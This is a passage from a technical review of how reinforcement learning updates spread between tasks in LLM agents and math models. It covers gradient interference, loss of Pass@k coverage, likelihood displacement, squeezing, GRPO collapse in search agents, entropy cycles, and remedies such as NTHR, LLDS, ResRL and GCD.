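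Interference and policy confounding overlap, because in both the habit spreads from one state to another through shared parameters. Policy confounding adds that training never corrects the error because the agent's own routine keeps it away from the states where the shortcut fails. Letting the agent practise in those states should help under either explanation, so that remedy would not distinguish them. The timing of the error might, because interference can begin with the first update, whereas policy confounding requires the agent to have formed a routine.

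In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model in one environment at a time and tested it in others, using ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, WebShop and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In their preliminary experiments, success rose in the training environment but fell in unseen environments as training went on. This does not conflict with the gains on ALFWorld's new task types, because those share rooms and commands with the seen types, while a model trained on household tasks has less to reuse in an online shop.

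The Meta researchers found that transfer between environments depended more on how much information the agent has to process in each state and how much planning the tasks require than on similar wording. ALFWorld had the least information per state and the poorest transfer. Similar wording did not predict which environments transferred best. For example, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld both involve finding and handling objects, but training on Sokoban produced better results in ScienceWorld than training on ALFWorld did.

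With only four environments, any such correlation is tentative, but the researchers also tested it by adding small irrelevant details to the agent's observations, which consistently improved transfer. The details may have forced the agent to find the information that matters instead of relying on a shortcut, as policy confounding would suggest. They may also have made the network represent different states less similarly, which would reduce interference. Having the agent reason step by step during training also helped preserve its performance in other environments, although it did not always improve results in the training environment.

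The Sokoban result is evidence against similar text being the main cause of transfer, but it does not refute gradient coupling. Similarity can increase both positive transfer and interference, so two environments with similar wording might still show little net transfer.

### Interference between mathematics problems

In mathematics, a model can attempt each problem hundreds of times, and a program can check the answers. Researchers can therefore measure both single-attempt accuracy and Pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. When *k* is large, Pass@k indicates the model's coverage, the range of problems it can solve at all.

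Nguyen and colleagues used this to study how training on some problems affects solutions to others. Before training, they had the model write four solutions to each of about 40,000 problems and kept these solutions as a fixed probing set. They then trained the model on the same collection for 500 updates of 64 problems each, or 32,000 problems in total. Because the model practised each problem less than once on average, almost every change in the probability of a probe solution came from training on other problems.

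The researchers tracked two quantities. The first is the average change in log-probability that an update causes in correct probe solutions:

$$\Delta^+ = \mathbb{E}_{x', \, y^+} \big( \log \pi_{t+1}(y^+ \mid x') - \log \pi_t(y^+ \mid x') \big)$$

Here *x′* is a problem, *y*<sup>+</sup> is a correct solution to it, and *t* counts the updates. A negative value means correct solutions are becoming less likely, which the paper calls negative interference. The other quantity is the average squared change over all probe solutions, correct or incorrect. It measures the strength of the influence but not its direction.

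During training, accuracy on a single attempt rose steadily, but Pass@256, averaged over four test sets, fell below that of the original model after about 300 updates and kept falling. Over the same period, the average influence on other problems grew stronger and Δ<sup>+</sup> trended downwards. The paper's final results cover three models on four test sets. With 100 or more attempts per problem, GRPO lowered coverage in ten of these 12 comparisons. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 11.6 to 29.4 per cent, while its Pass@256 fell from 66.9 to 60.7 per cent.

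A fall in the probability of the original correct solutions does not have to mean that the model is losing the ability to solve the problem. Let *P* be the total probability that the model gives a correct solution. If we average over all the original model's correct solutions to a problem, the change in their log-probability from the start of training to the end is exactly

$$\log \frac{P_{\text{new}}}{P_{\text{old}}} - D_{\text{KL}}$$

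The first term is positive if accuracy has improved. *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the mix of correct solutions has moved from the original mix and can never be negative. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, and training changes their probabilities from 10 per cent each to 59 and 1 per cent. The model's accuracy rises from 20 to 60 per cent, but the average log-probability of the two solutions falls by 0.26. Δ<sup>+</sup> therefore does not distinguish a loss of ability from a loss of variety.

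Nguyen and colleagues provide some evidence that ability is involved. They sampled pairs of checkpoints from training and found that the interference between them, measured on test problems, correlated strongly with the change in Pass@128 on all four test sets. Pass@k depends only on whether a solution is correct, so it is unaffected if the model merely settles on one way of writing it. But both quantities tended to fall over time, so checkpoints that were further apart would tend to show a larger fall in each. Comparing pairs separated by the same number of updates would be more convincing.

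One example closely resembles the case of the microwave and the fridge. The original models solved some problems by writing code and others by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language was more accurate on the training problems, and training gradually made the models use it for almost every problem. This preference carried over to Minerva, where code had been more accurate, and performance fell on the problems that the models had previously solved with code.

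*ReSI-Math* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to tracing the damage to a particular problem because it trained on one problem at a time. The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on three problems in turn, the second and third of which were variants of the same geometry question. By the end, the model solved four variants of that question on every attempt, but it had partly forgotten the first problem, so they trained it on that problem again.

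| Updates on the first problem | First problem | Four geometry variants | Accuracy on 192 other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 of 16 | 64 of 64 | 78.1% |
| 25 | 10 of 16 | 22 of 64 | 74.0% |
| 100 | 12 of 16 | 17 of 64 | 73.4% |
| 200 | 16 of 16 | 23 of 64 | 75.0% |

Cui and colleagues call this reverse interference. Practising one problem reduced success on the geometry variants from 100 to 36 per cent, far more than the three-point fall on other problems, so a general decline does not explain the drop. Most of it came in the first 25 updates, before the practised problem had begun to improve.

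Earlier in the same experiment, training on the second problem reduced success on the first but improved it on the third, the related geometry question. Over the first 50 updates, success on the first problem fell from 16 to 10 out of 16, while success on the third rose from 2 to 11. Success on the second problem itself rose only from 5 to 6.

These are single runs under extreme conditions, with hundreds of consecutive updates on one problem. A 2-billion-parameter model kept its mastery of the first problem throughout later training. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on its first problem, however, reduced its success on that problem from 5 out of 16 to zero and raised its success on another to 16 out of 16. Because the model got worse at the problem it was practising, unstable training is at least as likely an explanation as a conflict between problems. Ordinary training mixes many problems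 in each batch, which gives a model more chances to correct such damage.

### Why coverage shrinks

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the loss of coverage to winner-take-all learning, the pattern described earlier in bandits. The model rarely solves the harder problems, so it has few successes that could correct the interference from easier ones.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, put more emphasis on how training distributes its updates across problems. In RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answers and assigns the rewards. For a problem that the model solves with probability *p*, Pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. If the model succeeds once in eight attempts and *p* really is 1/8, Pass@256 is already so close to 1 that raising *p* cannot noticeably improve it. Further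 updates on that problem, which the researchers call overtraining, have no benefit for coverage but can still make the model's outputs less varied.

Over 20 passes of training on MATH, the share of problems a 7-billion-parameter model solved on at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16 to 64 per cent, so more and more of the training went into problems it had nearly mastered. Between the fifth pass and the last, average accuracy on two harder test sets rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while Pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

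In the same runs, the trained model also solved some problems that the original model had failed 256 times, but it failed a larger number that the original had solved. Some of these changes are due to chance, because a problem that a model solves on 0.3 per cent of attempts has a 46 per cent probability of going unsolved in 256 attempts. In a more informative experiment, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems that it had just failed eight times out of eight, and Pass@256 rose above the original model's on the harder test sets. Training only on problems with more successes could lower Pass@256, and the easier problems produced larger falls.

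This comparison changes both the difficulty of the problems and the sign of the updates. If all eight attempts fail, every update is a penalty, and if all eight succeed, every update is a reward. GRPO would learn nothing in either case, but this experiment used fixed rewards of +1 and −1. The benefit may therefore come partly from penalising wrong answers and not only from choosing harder problems.

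In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty by using GRPO for every group of problems. They left out MATH problems that the model could not solve even after training, sorted the rest by difficulty, and trained a 3-billion-parameter model for 512 updates on different subsets. The table gives Pass@128 on three test sets.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
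|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

The improvements over the original model are tiny. On MATH-500, 0.2 percentage points is one problem out of 500. The difference between training on hard and easy problems is larger, at 2.0 to 3.8 points on every test set. But when the researchers continued training on the hard problems for 2,048 updates, overall coverage fell. The model kept improving on problems the original model could not solve, but it gradually forgot easier ones.

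In the 2025 study, success on easy problems seemed to crowd out hard ones. Here, training on hard problems harms performance on easy ones. The influence formula allows for both because the inner product is symmetric, so training on either kind of problem can harm performance on the other if the model is not practising it.

Overtraining and interference concern different parts of the process, though they are sometimes presented as rival explanations. Overtraining describes which updates are wasteful, but it does not explain how an update on a solved problem makes the model fail another. The test problems in these studies were not in the training set, so any drop in performance on them must have come through shared parameters.

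A general loss of variety could also explain that shared effect, without any conflict between particular problems. A model that becomes more certain of its first choice everywhere would lose coverage because its 256 attempts at a problem would vary less. Nguyen and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both tested their models at a sampling temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens over unlikely ones. If trained models recovered the lost problems at a higher temperature, a general loss of variety would be the better explanation. If they did not, the updates had probably damaged the models' ability to solve those problems.

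The studies also differ on what a fall in coverage means for the value of training. Nguyen and colleagues treat it as evidence that reinforcement learning narrows what a model can do. The 2026 experiments show that an overall decline can hide gains on problems the model could not solve before. Both can be true of the same run because Pass@k is an average over a chosen set of problems. If the original model could already solve most of those problems, there is more room for losses than for gains.

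The two studies conflict more sharply over what happens inside the network. In the 2025 study, each update affected other problems more as training went on, which the researchers took as a sign that gradients for different problems were becoming more alike. The 2026 paper, which has the same first author, finds that reinforcement learning barely changes the gradients. Nguyen and colleagues replaced publicly released models with linear approximations, which assume that the logits keep responding to the parameters as they did at the start of training. The divergence between the approximation's output and the real model's was only 0.04 to 0.13 for four models trained with reinforcement learning, but 12.7 and 17.9 for two models trained by imitation. The internal representations and the inner products between the gradients of 256 samples also changed much less under reinforcement learning.

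The prediction gap, the factor *e<sub>a</sub>* − *p* in the influence formula, could reconcile the two results. Suppose a token in one of the original solutions has a probability of 0.9, and so a gap of 0.1. If training lowers its probability to 0.5, the gap grows to 0.5, and each later update can change the token's log-probability up to five times as much. As the model moves away from its original solutions, their probabilities would become more sensitive to every update, even if the logits still depended on the parameters in the same way and the network represented the problems no more similarly than before.

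A stable network would also explain why GRPO did not reduce the gradient cosines in ALFWorld. Training apparently does not separate conflicting states by itself, at least in runs of ordinary length, although the linear approximation began to fail when Nguyen and colleagues trained on hard problems for much longer. An agent can still learn states that it practises. In the kitchen example, the agent slowly learned both tasks even though its representations never changed.

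## When penalties on wrong responses lower the probability of right ones

Penalties can spread between responses, just as rewards do. When an attempt fails, GRPO lowers the probability of everything the agent wrote in it. The influence formula predicts that this will also make similar responses less likely, including correct ones.

Suppose an agent has to heat an apple and put it on the countertop. It succeeds in one attempt, but in another it finds the apple, heats it and then puts it in a drawer. Almost all the text of the failed attempt also appears in the successful one, so penalizing the failure lowers the probability of much of the text that rewarding the success is meant to make more likely.

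### When the penalty outweighs the reward

If rewards are 1 or 0, all the successful attempts in a group have the same advantage, all the failed ones have the same negative advantage, and the two totals cancel. Let *g*<sub>+</sub> be the average log-probability gradient of the successful attempts and *g*<sub>−</sub> that of the failed ones. The group's update moves the parameters along *g*<sub>+</sub> − *g*<sub>−</sub>, so for a small step the average log-probability of the successful attempts changes in proportion to

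$$|g_+|^2 - \langle g_+, g_- \rangle$$

The first term comes from the rewards and the second from the penalties. If both gradients have a length of 1 and their cosine is 0.9, the result is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the successful attempts gain a tenth of what the rewards alone would give them. If the failed attempts' gradient is 1.2 times as long, the result is 1 − 1.08 = −0.08, and the successful attempts become less likely despite being rewarded.

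Within one group, similarity alone can't cause a fall in the probability of right responses. The inner product of two gradients never exceeds the product of their lengths, so the failed attempts must also have a longer average gradient than the successful ones. This can happen if they contain more tokens, or if they contain words to which the model assigned low probability, which have larger prediction gaps.

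### Likelihood displacement

Researchers first noticed the problem in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. DPO widens the gap between their log-probabilities, but both can fall as it does. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) named this *likelihood displacement* and called it benign if the lost probability goes to equally good responses and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

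Penalizing a wrong response can lower the probability of the right one even with a single prompt and one-word answers. When the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85 to as little as 1 per cent, averaged over ten runs. Some of the lost probability went to a variant of "No" with a space in front, but "Yes" also gained.

The output layer helps explain why. Suppose its weights along one direction of the representation are −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". Training to favour "No" over "Never" moves the representation by the difference between their weights, −1 − (−2) = +1. If the output layer stays fixed, the logit of "Never" falls by 2, that of "No" falls by 1, and that of "Yes" rises by 1. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but "Yes" gains the most.

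In a more worrying case, Razin and colleagues used preference training to teach an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. To find the pairs responsible, they add up the hidden states at every token of the preferred response to get *H*<sub>+</sub>, do the same for the other response to get *H*<sub>−</sub>, and compute

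$$\langle H_+, H_- \rangle - |H_+|^2$$

This is the earlier expression with its sign reversed and hidden states in place of gradients. Removing high-scoring pairs prevented the loss of refusals and worked better than adding a term that trains the model to imitate the preferred response.

### The squeezing effect

A penalty can also lower the probability of a correct response that has nothing in common with the wrong one. Ren calls this the *squeezing effect*, and the softmax function causes it. A penalty on one response raises the logits of the others in proportion to their current probabilities. The most likely of these therefore gains the most, and less likely ones can lose probability when softmax rescales the total to 1.

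The table shows the result of one penalty in a model with three possible responses, assuming that only the last layer changes and that the step size and the length of the representation are both 1.

| | Most likely alternative | Correct response | Penalised response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before penalising an unlikely response | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| After | 95.6% | 4.3% | 0.2% |
| Before penalising a likely response | 45% | 4.5% | 50.5% |
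| After | 66.5% | 4.4% | 29.0% |

The correct response loses more than half its probability when the penalised response was already unlikely, but barely changes when the penalised response was likely. Squeezing should therefore be weaker in GRPO, which penalises responses that the model has just produced, than in DPO, which often uses responses that the model would rarely write itself.

GRPO has a second protection, because the part of the update that depends on the current probabilities is the same for every attempt in a given state, so it cancels when the advantages add up to zero. This works only until the attempts' texts diverge, which puts each attempt in a different state. Ren tested what happens after that with a small model that predicts one of 16 tokens from the token before it. Rewarding random sequences made its predictions flatter, but penalising other random sequences at the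 same time made them more concentrated on a few tokens.

Interference through similar representations mainly affects responses that resemble the penalised one, while squeezing lowers the probability of almost all responses except the most probable ones. Ren found that even random strings of words lost probability much faster during DPO than in ordinary fine-tuning, while a sequence made of the model's most probable token at each position gained probability. This suggests squeezing, since the random strings resembled neither response in the preference pair.

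Ren's remedy is to train the model to imitate both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO starts, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely when DPO penalizes them. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT chose the resulting model's responses over those of an ordinary DPO model in 69 per cent of comparisons, and Claude did in 60 per cent.

### Measuring the effect in GRPO

Deng and colleagues used mathematics questions to test whether GRPO has the same problem. They had a model generate eight solutions to each question and kept the questions with both correct and incorrect solutions. For each of these, they reset the model to its original parameters, made one GRPO update on that question alone, and measured the average change in the log-probability of the correct solutions.

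With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, correct solutions became less likely on a significant share of the questions. With two small Qwen models, many correct solutions became only slightly more likely. The term *lazy likelihood displacement* covers both outcomes. Training with only the rewards raised the likelihood of correct solutions several times as much as training with the penalties on many questions, although it raised it less on some.

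Gains were smallest on questions where the wrong solutions were nearly right or gave the right answer in the wrong format. The researchers give examples of this, and they also ranked the questions by a score for how much the hidden states of right and wrong solutions overlap. The ten highest-scoring questions included five or six of the ten with the smallest gains, compared with about two for a random ranking.

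A Qwen model trained only on its correct responses, with no penalties for wrong ones, averaged 39.8 per cent on five mathematics tests, 1.3 percentage points below ordinary GRPO. About half of this difference comes from a single problem in AIME, a competition with only 30 problems, so the difference is weak evidence that penalties are useful. Removing the penalties generally raised the probability of the sampled correct solutions more than GRPO did, but it did not improve accuracy, so that probability alone is not a reliable way to judge training. As with the probing solutions in the previous section, a model can become less likely to repeat particular solutions while getting better at finding others.

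### Sparing the words that right solutions share

Deng and colleagues' remedy, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), keeps most penalties but weakens those that most reduce the probability of correct solutions. It compares each token in a wrong solution with every token in the correct solutions to the same question. For each pair, it multiplies the similarity of the hidden states by the similarity of the prediction gaps, which gives the last-layer inner product derived earlier. It then sums these products for each wrong-solution token and reduces or removes the penalty on that token if the sum exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on how strongly the correct solutions reinforce one another.

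One question asks how many numbers below 30 are both odd and prime. A wrong solution lists the primes correctly but ends its list of odd numbers at 27, so it leaves 29 out of the overlap and answers 8 instead of 9. The tokens with high scores include "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which a correct solution also needs.

In the one-step test, NTHR raised the probability of correct solutions more than GRPO did on every question. Sparing the same number of randomly chosen tokens helped much less, so the benefit does not come simply from having fewer penalties. After full training, the average scores on the five tests were:

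| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 9.5% | 11.7% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 23.1% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4% | 33.9% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1% | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder training problems | 19.1% | 37.8% | 39.6% |

The gains are consistent but fragile, because small tests count as much as large ones in the average. The 3-billion-parameter model's average rose 2.4 points because it solved one more AIME problem and five more of the 40 problems in another competition, AMC. On the much larger MATH-500 and OlympiadBench tests, it scored 1.0 and 3.1 points lower than with plain GRPO. NTHR also helped household agents little (see the next section).

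### Collapse in search agents

Lazy likelihood displacement seems to do modest harm in mathematics, but Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, argue that it can ruin an entire training run for agents that use a search engine. Given a factual question, their agents write a query, read passages from Wikipedia, and then either search again or answer.

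In a typical run, the reward rose at first while the log-probability of correct responses stayed flat. Between about updates 60 and 120, the log-probability fell slowly while the reward kept rising. The log-probability then dropped sharply, the gradients grew, the reward fell and the run collapsed. The decline in log-probability was therefore a much earlier warning sign than the decline in reward.

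The researchers repeated the one-step test at several points in training. Between updates 120 and 140, a single GRPO update made the correct responses less likely on more than half of the questions. They describe a "death spiral" in which correct responses lose probability, the model becomes less certain of the text it generates, the prediction gaps grow, and the next penalties lower the probability of correct responses even more. Under their theorem, wrong responses must resemble correct ones and have low probability under the model for the probability of correct responses to fall. This fits the earlier requirement that failed attempts have the longer gradient.

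They trace much of the resemblance to the first search. By update 140, about 60 per cent of failed attempts began with a query that found the same documents as a successful attempt, so penalizing those attempts also penalizes good queries.

However, a first query does not become less likely just because successful and failed attempts share it. Suppose every successful attempt in a group begins with the same query, and so do 60 per cent of the failed ones. Because the advantages sum to zero across the group, the penalties remove 60 per cent of the credit that the query receives from the successes, leaving 40 per cent. The overlap explains why a good query might gain little probability, but something else must cause a loss, such as unlikely words elsewhere in the failed attempts or updates for other questions.

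To prevent the collapse, Deng and colleagues add a term called LLDS to the training loss, applied only to attempts whose advantage is zero or positive. If the total log-probability of an action has fallen since the agent produced it, the term penalises the fall for each token that became less likely. A 3-billion-parameter model collapsed at about update 200 without this term and at about update 220 with a weight of 0.01. With a weight of 0.2, it was still stable at update 500.

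The table gives the average share of exactly correct answers on seven sets of questions. The GRPO figures are earlier published results from the best checkpoint before each collapse.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | 31.2% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | 33.6% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 35.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 39.6% | 48.3% |

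The smaller base model tended to search only once. A variant with weaker protection for the final answer encouraged it to search more and raised its score to 44.0 per cent. Part of the improvement in all four models probably comes from being able to train for longer. PPO, which is more stable than GRPO in this setting, had already reached 43.1 per cent with the larger base model, so the advantage over a stable method is smaller than it appears in the table.

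The runs no longer collapsed once LLDS limited the fall in likelihood, so that fall was probably part of the cause. But LLDS also keeps the policy closer to its previous version, which might stabilize training whatever causes the collapses. Other researchers have attributed these collapses to small differences between the probabilities computed when generating text and those computed when training on it. Applying an equally strong constraint to randomly chosen tokens, as in the NTHR experiment, would help distinguish these explanations.

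### Cycles of entropy

Li and colleagues describe agents that pass through a similar crisis and often recover from it, several times in one run. They track the policy's *entropy*, which measures how widely it spreads its probability:

$$H = -\sum_y \pi(y) \log \pi(y)$$

The sum covers every possible response *y*. A policy that always gives the same response has an entropy of zero. With two equally likely responses the entropy is 0.69, and if one of them has a probability of 99 per cent it is 0.06. When language models learn to solve mathematics problems in a single response, their entropy usually drops early and stays low. The entropy of ALFWorld and WebShop agents trained with GRPO or GiGPO repeatedly rose sharply and fell again.

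In Li and colleagues' account, the agent first learns to write valid commands, so its attempts become more alike. Penalties on failed attempts then lower the probability of valid commands. The lost probability spreads over many less likely responses, which raises the entropy and makes the agent's attempts more varied. They then interfere less with one another, and the probability of correct attempts recovers. As the agent settles on those, its attempts become alike again and the cycle restarts.

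Their Lemma 3.2 covers the fall in likelihood. For attempt *j* in a group of *G*, let *c<sub>j</sub>* be the inner product of its gradient with the group's mean gradient. For small steps, the group's average log-probability changes in proportion to Σ *A<sub>j</sub>c<sub>j</sub>*, so it falls when

$$\sum_{j=1}^{G} A_j c_j < 0$$

The sum is negative only if the failed attempts align more strongly with the group than the successful ones do, because equal inner products cancel. For example, if one attempt in four succeeds, and *c<sub>j</sub>* is 1 for the success and 2 for each failure, the sum is 1.73 − 3.46 = −1.73.

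The average in the lemma includes the failed attempts, which are supposed to become less likely. A fall in the average therefore doesn't prove that correct attempts have lost probability. Proving that requires the stricter condition given at the start of this section.

The evidence for the links in the cycle varies:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Similar hidden states strengthen interference | Proved for the last layer when the prediction gaps also align; the effect of the earlier layers is unknown |
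| The group's average log-probability falls when Σ *A<sub>j</sub>c<sub>j</sub>* is negative | Proved for small steps |
| Failed attempts interfere more before a surge than after it | Observed in a 3-billion-parameter model on WebShop |
| Valid attempts lose probability during a surge | Observed |
| Entropy rises when likely responses lose log-probability relative to unlikely ones | Proved |
| Varied attempts reduce interference and allow recovery | Argued, with some support from the WebShop measurement |
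| Renewed similarity starts the next surge | Argued from the repeated pattern |

The observed fall in the probability of valid attempts is weaker evidence than it looks. Li and colleagues average the log-probabilities of the attempts sampled at each point in training, and the average log-probability of a policy's own samples is, by definition, its negative entropy. Once nearly all attempts are valid, a fall in their average log-probability is almost the same measurement as a rise in entropy, so it cannot show what caused that rise. The one-step tests avoid this problem because they score the same responses before and after an update.

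Squeezing is an unlikely cause of the entropy surges because it concentrates probability on the model's most probable responses, which tends to lower entropy. Interference through similar representations is a more plausible cause because it can lower the probability of those responses.

An entropy surge can do lasting damage. While entropy was high, the agents repeated sentences more often, and on WebShop they chose product attributes that did not appear on the page. If such an attempt still succeeds, its reward reinforces these habits, which often persisted after entropy had fallen. In one run, a 1-billion-parameter model's reward dropped to zero after a surge and training failed. As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose SEAL, a loss that separates the representations of right and wrong attempts (see the next section).

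### Penalising only what right attempts do not share

Penalties can also keep a model's responses varied, a benefit that a remedy should preserve. Negative sample reinforcement (NSR) relies on this effect and learns mainly from failures. *ResRL* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach but weakens the penalty on tokens whose representations resemble those of tokens in correct responses.

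For each question, ResRL collects the hidden states of tokens from the correct responses and subtracts their average. It then finds the 64 directions along which they vary most. Each token in a wrong response gets a score equal to the part of its hidden state that these directions cannot account for:

$$R = \frac{1}{d} \, |(I - P)x|^2$$

Here *x* is the token's hidden state minus the same average, *d* is its number of dimensions, and *P* projects it onto the 64 directions. Suppose there are only two dimensions and the correct tokens vary only along the first. A wrong token at (3, 0) scores 0 and receives the weakest penalty, while one at (0, 3) scores 4.5 and receives a much stronger one. ResRL also divides all rewards by 10.

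Lin and colleagues prove that a higher score lowers the limit on how closely a wrong token's representation can align with those of correct tokens. A low score does not necessarily mean that the penalty would do harm, because harm also depends on the prediction gaps, which the score does not measure. The proof concerns the representation that enters the output layer, but the method uses the representation from one layer earlier, which gave better results. The theory therefore motivates ResRL but does not guarantee that it reduces interference.

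The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests, with 16 attempts at each problem.

| Model | GRPO | NSR | ResRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.9% | 47.5% | 48.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.1% | 52.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.2% | 61.9% | 64.7% |

The paper's headline improvement of 9.4 per cent over NSR is relative, and corresponds to 4.9 percentage points on the 4-billion-parameter model. The gains on the other two models are 1.1 and 2.8 points. The 4-billion-parameter model's Pass@128 on three competition tests was also 7.0 per cent higher than with NSR, so its accuracy improved without reducing coverage.

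With a 7-billion-parameter model, ResRL succeeded on 86.7 per cent of ALFWorld tasks and 71.5 per cent of WebShop tasks, compared with 74.8 and 65.6 per cent for GRPO. Most of the ALFWorld gain came from tasks that involve examining an object or placing two objects. Success on tasks that involve cooling an object rose only from 77.7 to 78.7 per cent.

These comparisons leave out NSR, so the improvement could come from the smaller rewards rather than from sparing shared tokens. Smaller rewards could help because they would also weaken the leak from heating to cooling. Lin and colleagues do include NSR in a test of agents that call software functions over several turns. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 41.3 per cent with ResRL and 36.4 per cent with NSR, which suggests that choosing which tokens to penalise also helps when an agent acts over several steps.

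## Training the agent to tell good actions from bad

NTHR and ResRL weaken some of the penalties on failed attempts. Liu and colleagues instead try to change the agent's representations, so that rewarding the agent for using the microwave in a heating task has less effect on a cooling task. Their method, *Generative Classification Disentanglement* (GCD), trains the agent to classify actions as good or bad in text, as well as to take them. This should separate its representations of good and bad actions.

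### How GCD works

GCD runs alongside ordinary GRPO training and reuses individual steps from its attempts. Each step consists of a state and the agent's response, which GCD labels good or bad.

Two rules provide some of the labels. If the observation at a step comes up again later in the episode, the action taken there counts as bad, because it probably achieved nothing. The last action of a successful episode counts as good, because it completed the task.

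These rules label few actions as good. In a successful episode where four observations recur, the rules would label four actions bad and one good. An agent could then classify 80 per cent of them correctly by calling every action bad. To get more examples of good actions, Liu and colleagues have DeepSeek-V3 vote on other actions, then add the ones it labels good.

The agent is then given the role of an expert evaluator in a new prompt, which contains a state and a response. It reasons about the action, answers 1 for good or 0 for obviously poor, and adds a sentence of general advice. It writes several judgements of the same action, and each one that matches the label receives a reward. GRPO scores the judgements against one another, as it does with attempts at a task.

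The complete training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{GCD}}$$

Both terms update the same network, so learning to judge also changes how the agent acts. The researchers had the network write its judgements as text instead of giving it a separate output for them, because earlier work had found that acting and evaluating can interfere with each other when they share layers. They report that written judgements conflict less with the agent's main task.

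To judge actions well, the network has to respond differently to "go to microwave" in a heating task and in a cleaning task, where the agent needs the sink. If it learns to represent those two states less similarly, the last-layer inner product between them falls, and an update on one state affects the other less. But the agent judges an action after reading it, in a prompt with different wording. The interference depends on the representation just before the agent writes "microwave" while acting, so learning to judge reduces it only if the separation between the states carries over to acting.

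The researchers can also group the agent's advice by theme, have a language model condense each theme into one general rule, and add the rules to the agent's prompts during training, but not during testing. The rules should bring habitual mistakes below the tipping point described earlier.

Training with GCD takes more compute because the agent has to generate judgements as well as attempts, and DeepSeek-V3 has to generate votes. GCD adds no compute after training, since the finished agent acts without generating judgements.

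### Results on unseen types of task

With the 7-billion-parameter model, GCD clearly improved success on the ALFWorld task types missing from training:

| Training method | Success on unseen ALFWorld types |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.1% |
| GRPO with NTHR | 49.5% |
| GRPO with GCD | 57.2% |
| GRPO with GCD and suggestions | 61.5% |

Success on seen tasks stayed near 93 per cent, so the gap between seen and unseen types narrowed from about 45 points to just over 30. Almost a third of the improvement came from the suggestions, which describe in words what the agent should avoid.

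NTHR helped very little. Liu and colleagues argue that in mathematics, the tokens shared by right and wrong answers are often logical connectives, while in agent tasks the shared text describes plans and actions. On this account, weakening penalties on that text is much like removing them. ResRL's results count somewhat against this explanation, since it also weakens penalties on shared tokens and improved on GRPO by 12 points in ALFWorld.

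A simpler reason is that NTHR addresses a different problem. It protects right answers from penalties on wrong answers to the same question. The microwave habit spreads from one task to another through rewards, which NTHR does not change. NTHR's weak result on unseen types is therefore little evidence for or against gradient coupling.

The next table compares training runs of the 3-billion-parameter model, all of which begin with the cold start described earlier. Two of the variants add 100 samples of another kind to the cold start, in which the model either predicts an action's outcome or judges whether the action is good. The run in the last row also adds GCD's classification task during reinforcement learning.

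| | ALFWorld L0 | L1 | L2 | ScienceWorld L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 88.3% | 87.2% | 50.4% | 53.1% | 51.3% | 28.4% |
| With prediction samples | 88.7% | 87.9% | 53.8% | 55.3% | 53.4% | 31.7% |
| With judgement samples | 89.2% | 87.4% | 56.7% | 53.8% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| With judgement samples and GCD | 91.2% | 90.4% | 63.5% | 55.3% | 54.2% | 37.9% |

The judgement samples alone raised success on unseen ALFWorld types by 6.3 points, and GCD's task added another 6.8. The prediction samples, which don't label actions as good or bad, still raised it by 3.4 points. In ScienceWorld, their gain on unseen types was two thirds of the judgement samples' gain. Some of the improvement therefore seems to come from learning how the environment works. Prediction might also separate representations, since heating and cooling an apple have different results, but it doesn't train the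 agent to tell good actions from bad.

The gains look largest on new task types partly because the agent has more room to improve there. In ALFWorld, the full method cut the 3-billion-parameter model's failures by about a quarter in all three groups, from 11.7 to 8.8 per cent on seen tasks, from 12.8 to 9.6 on new cases and from 49.6 to 36.5 on new types. If the method mainly corrected interference that training does not penalise, it should cut failures by a larger proportion on new types. It did so in ScienceWorld, where failures fell by 5 per cent on seen tasks and 13 per cent on new types, and with the 7-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, which barely improved on seen tasks.

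### Separation from outcomes alone

GCD gives the agent information that GRPO does not, such as assessments from DeepSeek-V3. *Separation-Enhanced Agent Learning* (SEAL) is meant to separate representations without new information. Li and colleagues designed it to prevent the entropy surges described in the previous section.

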